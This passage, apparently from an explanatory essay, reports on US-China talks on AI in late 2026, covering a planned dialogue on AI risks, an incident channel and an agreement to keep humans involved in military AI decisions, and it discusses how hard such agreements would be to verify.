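The two governments have since agreed to some of the dialogue he called for. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The governments also agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to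 set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two countries also planned a memorandum on military crisis communications, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

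Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and always keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

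This gives Mahbubani some support, since two governments competing hard over chips have still found reasons to talk, much as he said they should. But he has not said what he would want them to agree on, and the terms are hard to settle. A human "involved" in a military decision might study each target carefully or approve a long list in a few seconds. An incident channel works only if the country that has the accident chooses to report it, which means admitting a weakness to its main rival.

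Checking compliance with an agreement on AI would be harder than checking arms control was in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could count missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can also show large data centres, but not what a company is training inside or whether it tested a model before release. A binding agreement on training or testing would probably need inspectors or monitoring equipment in the buildings.
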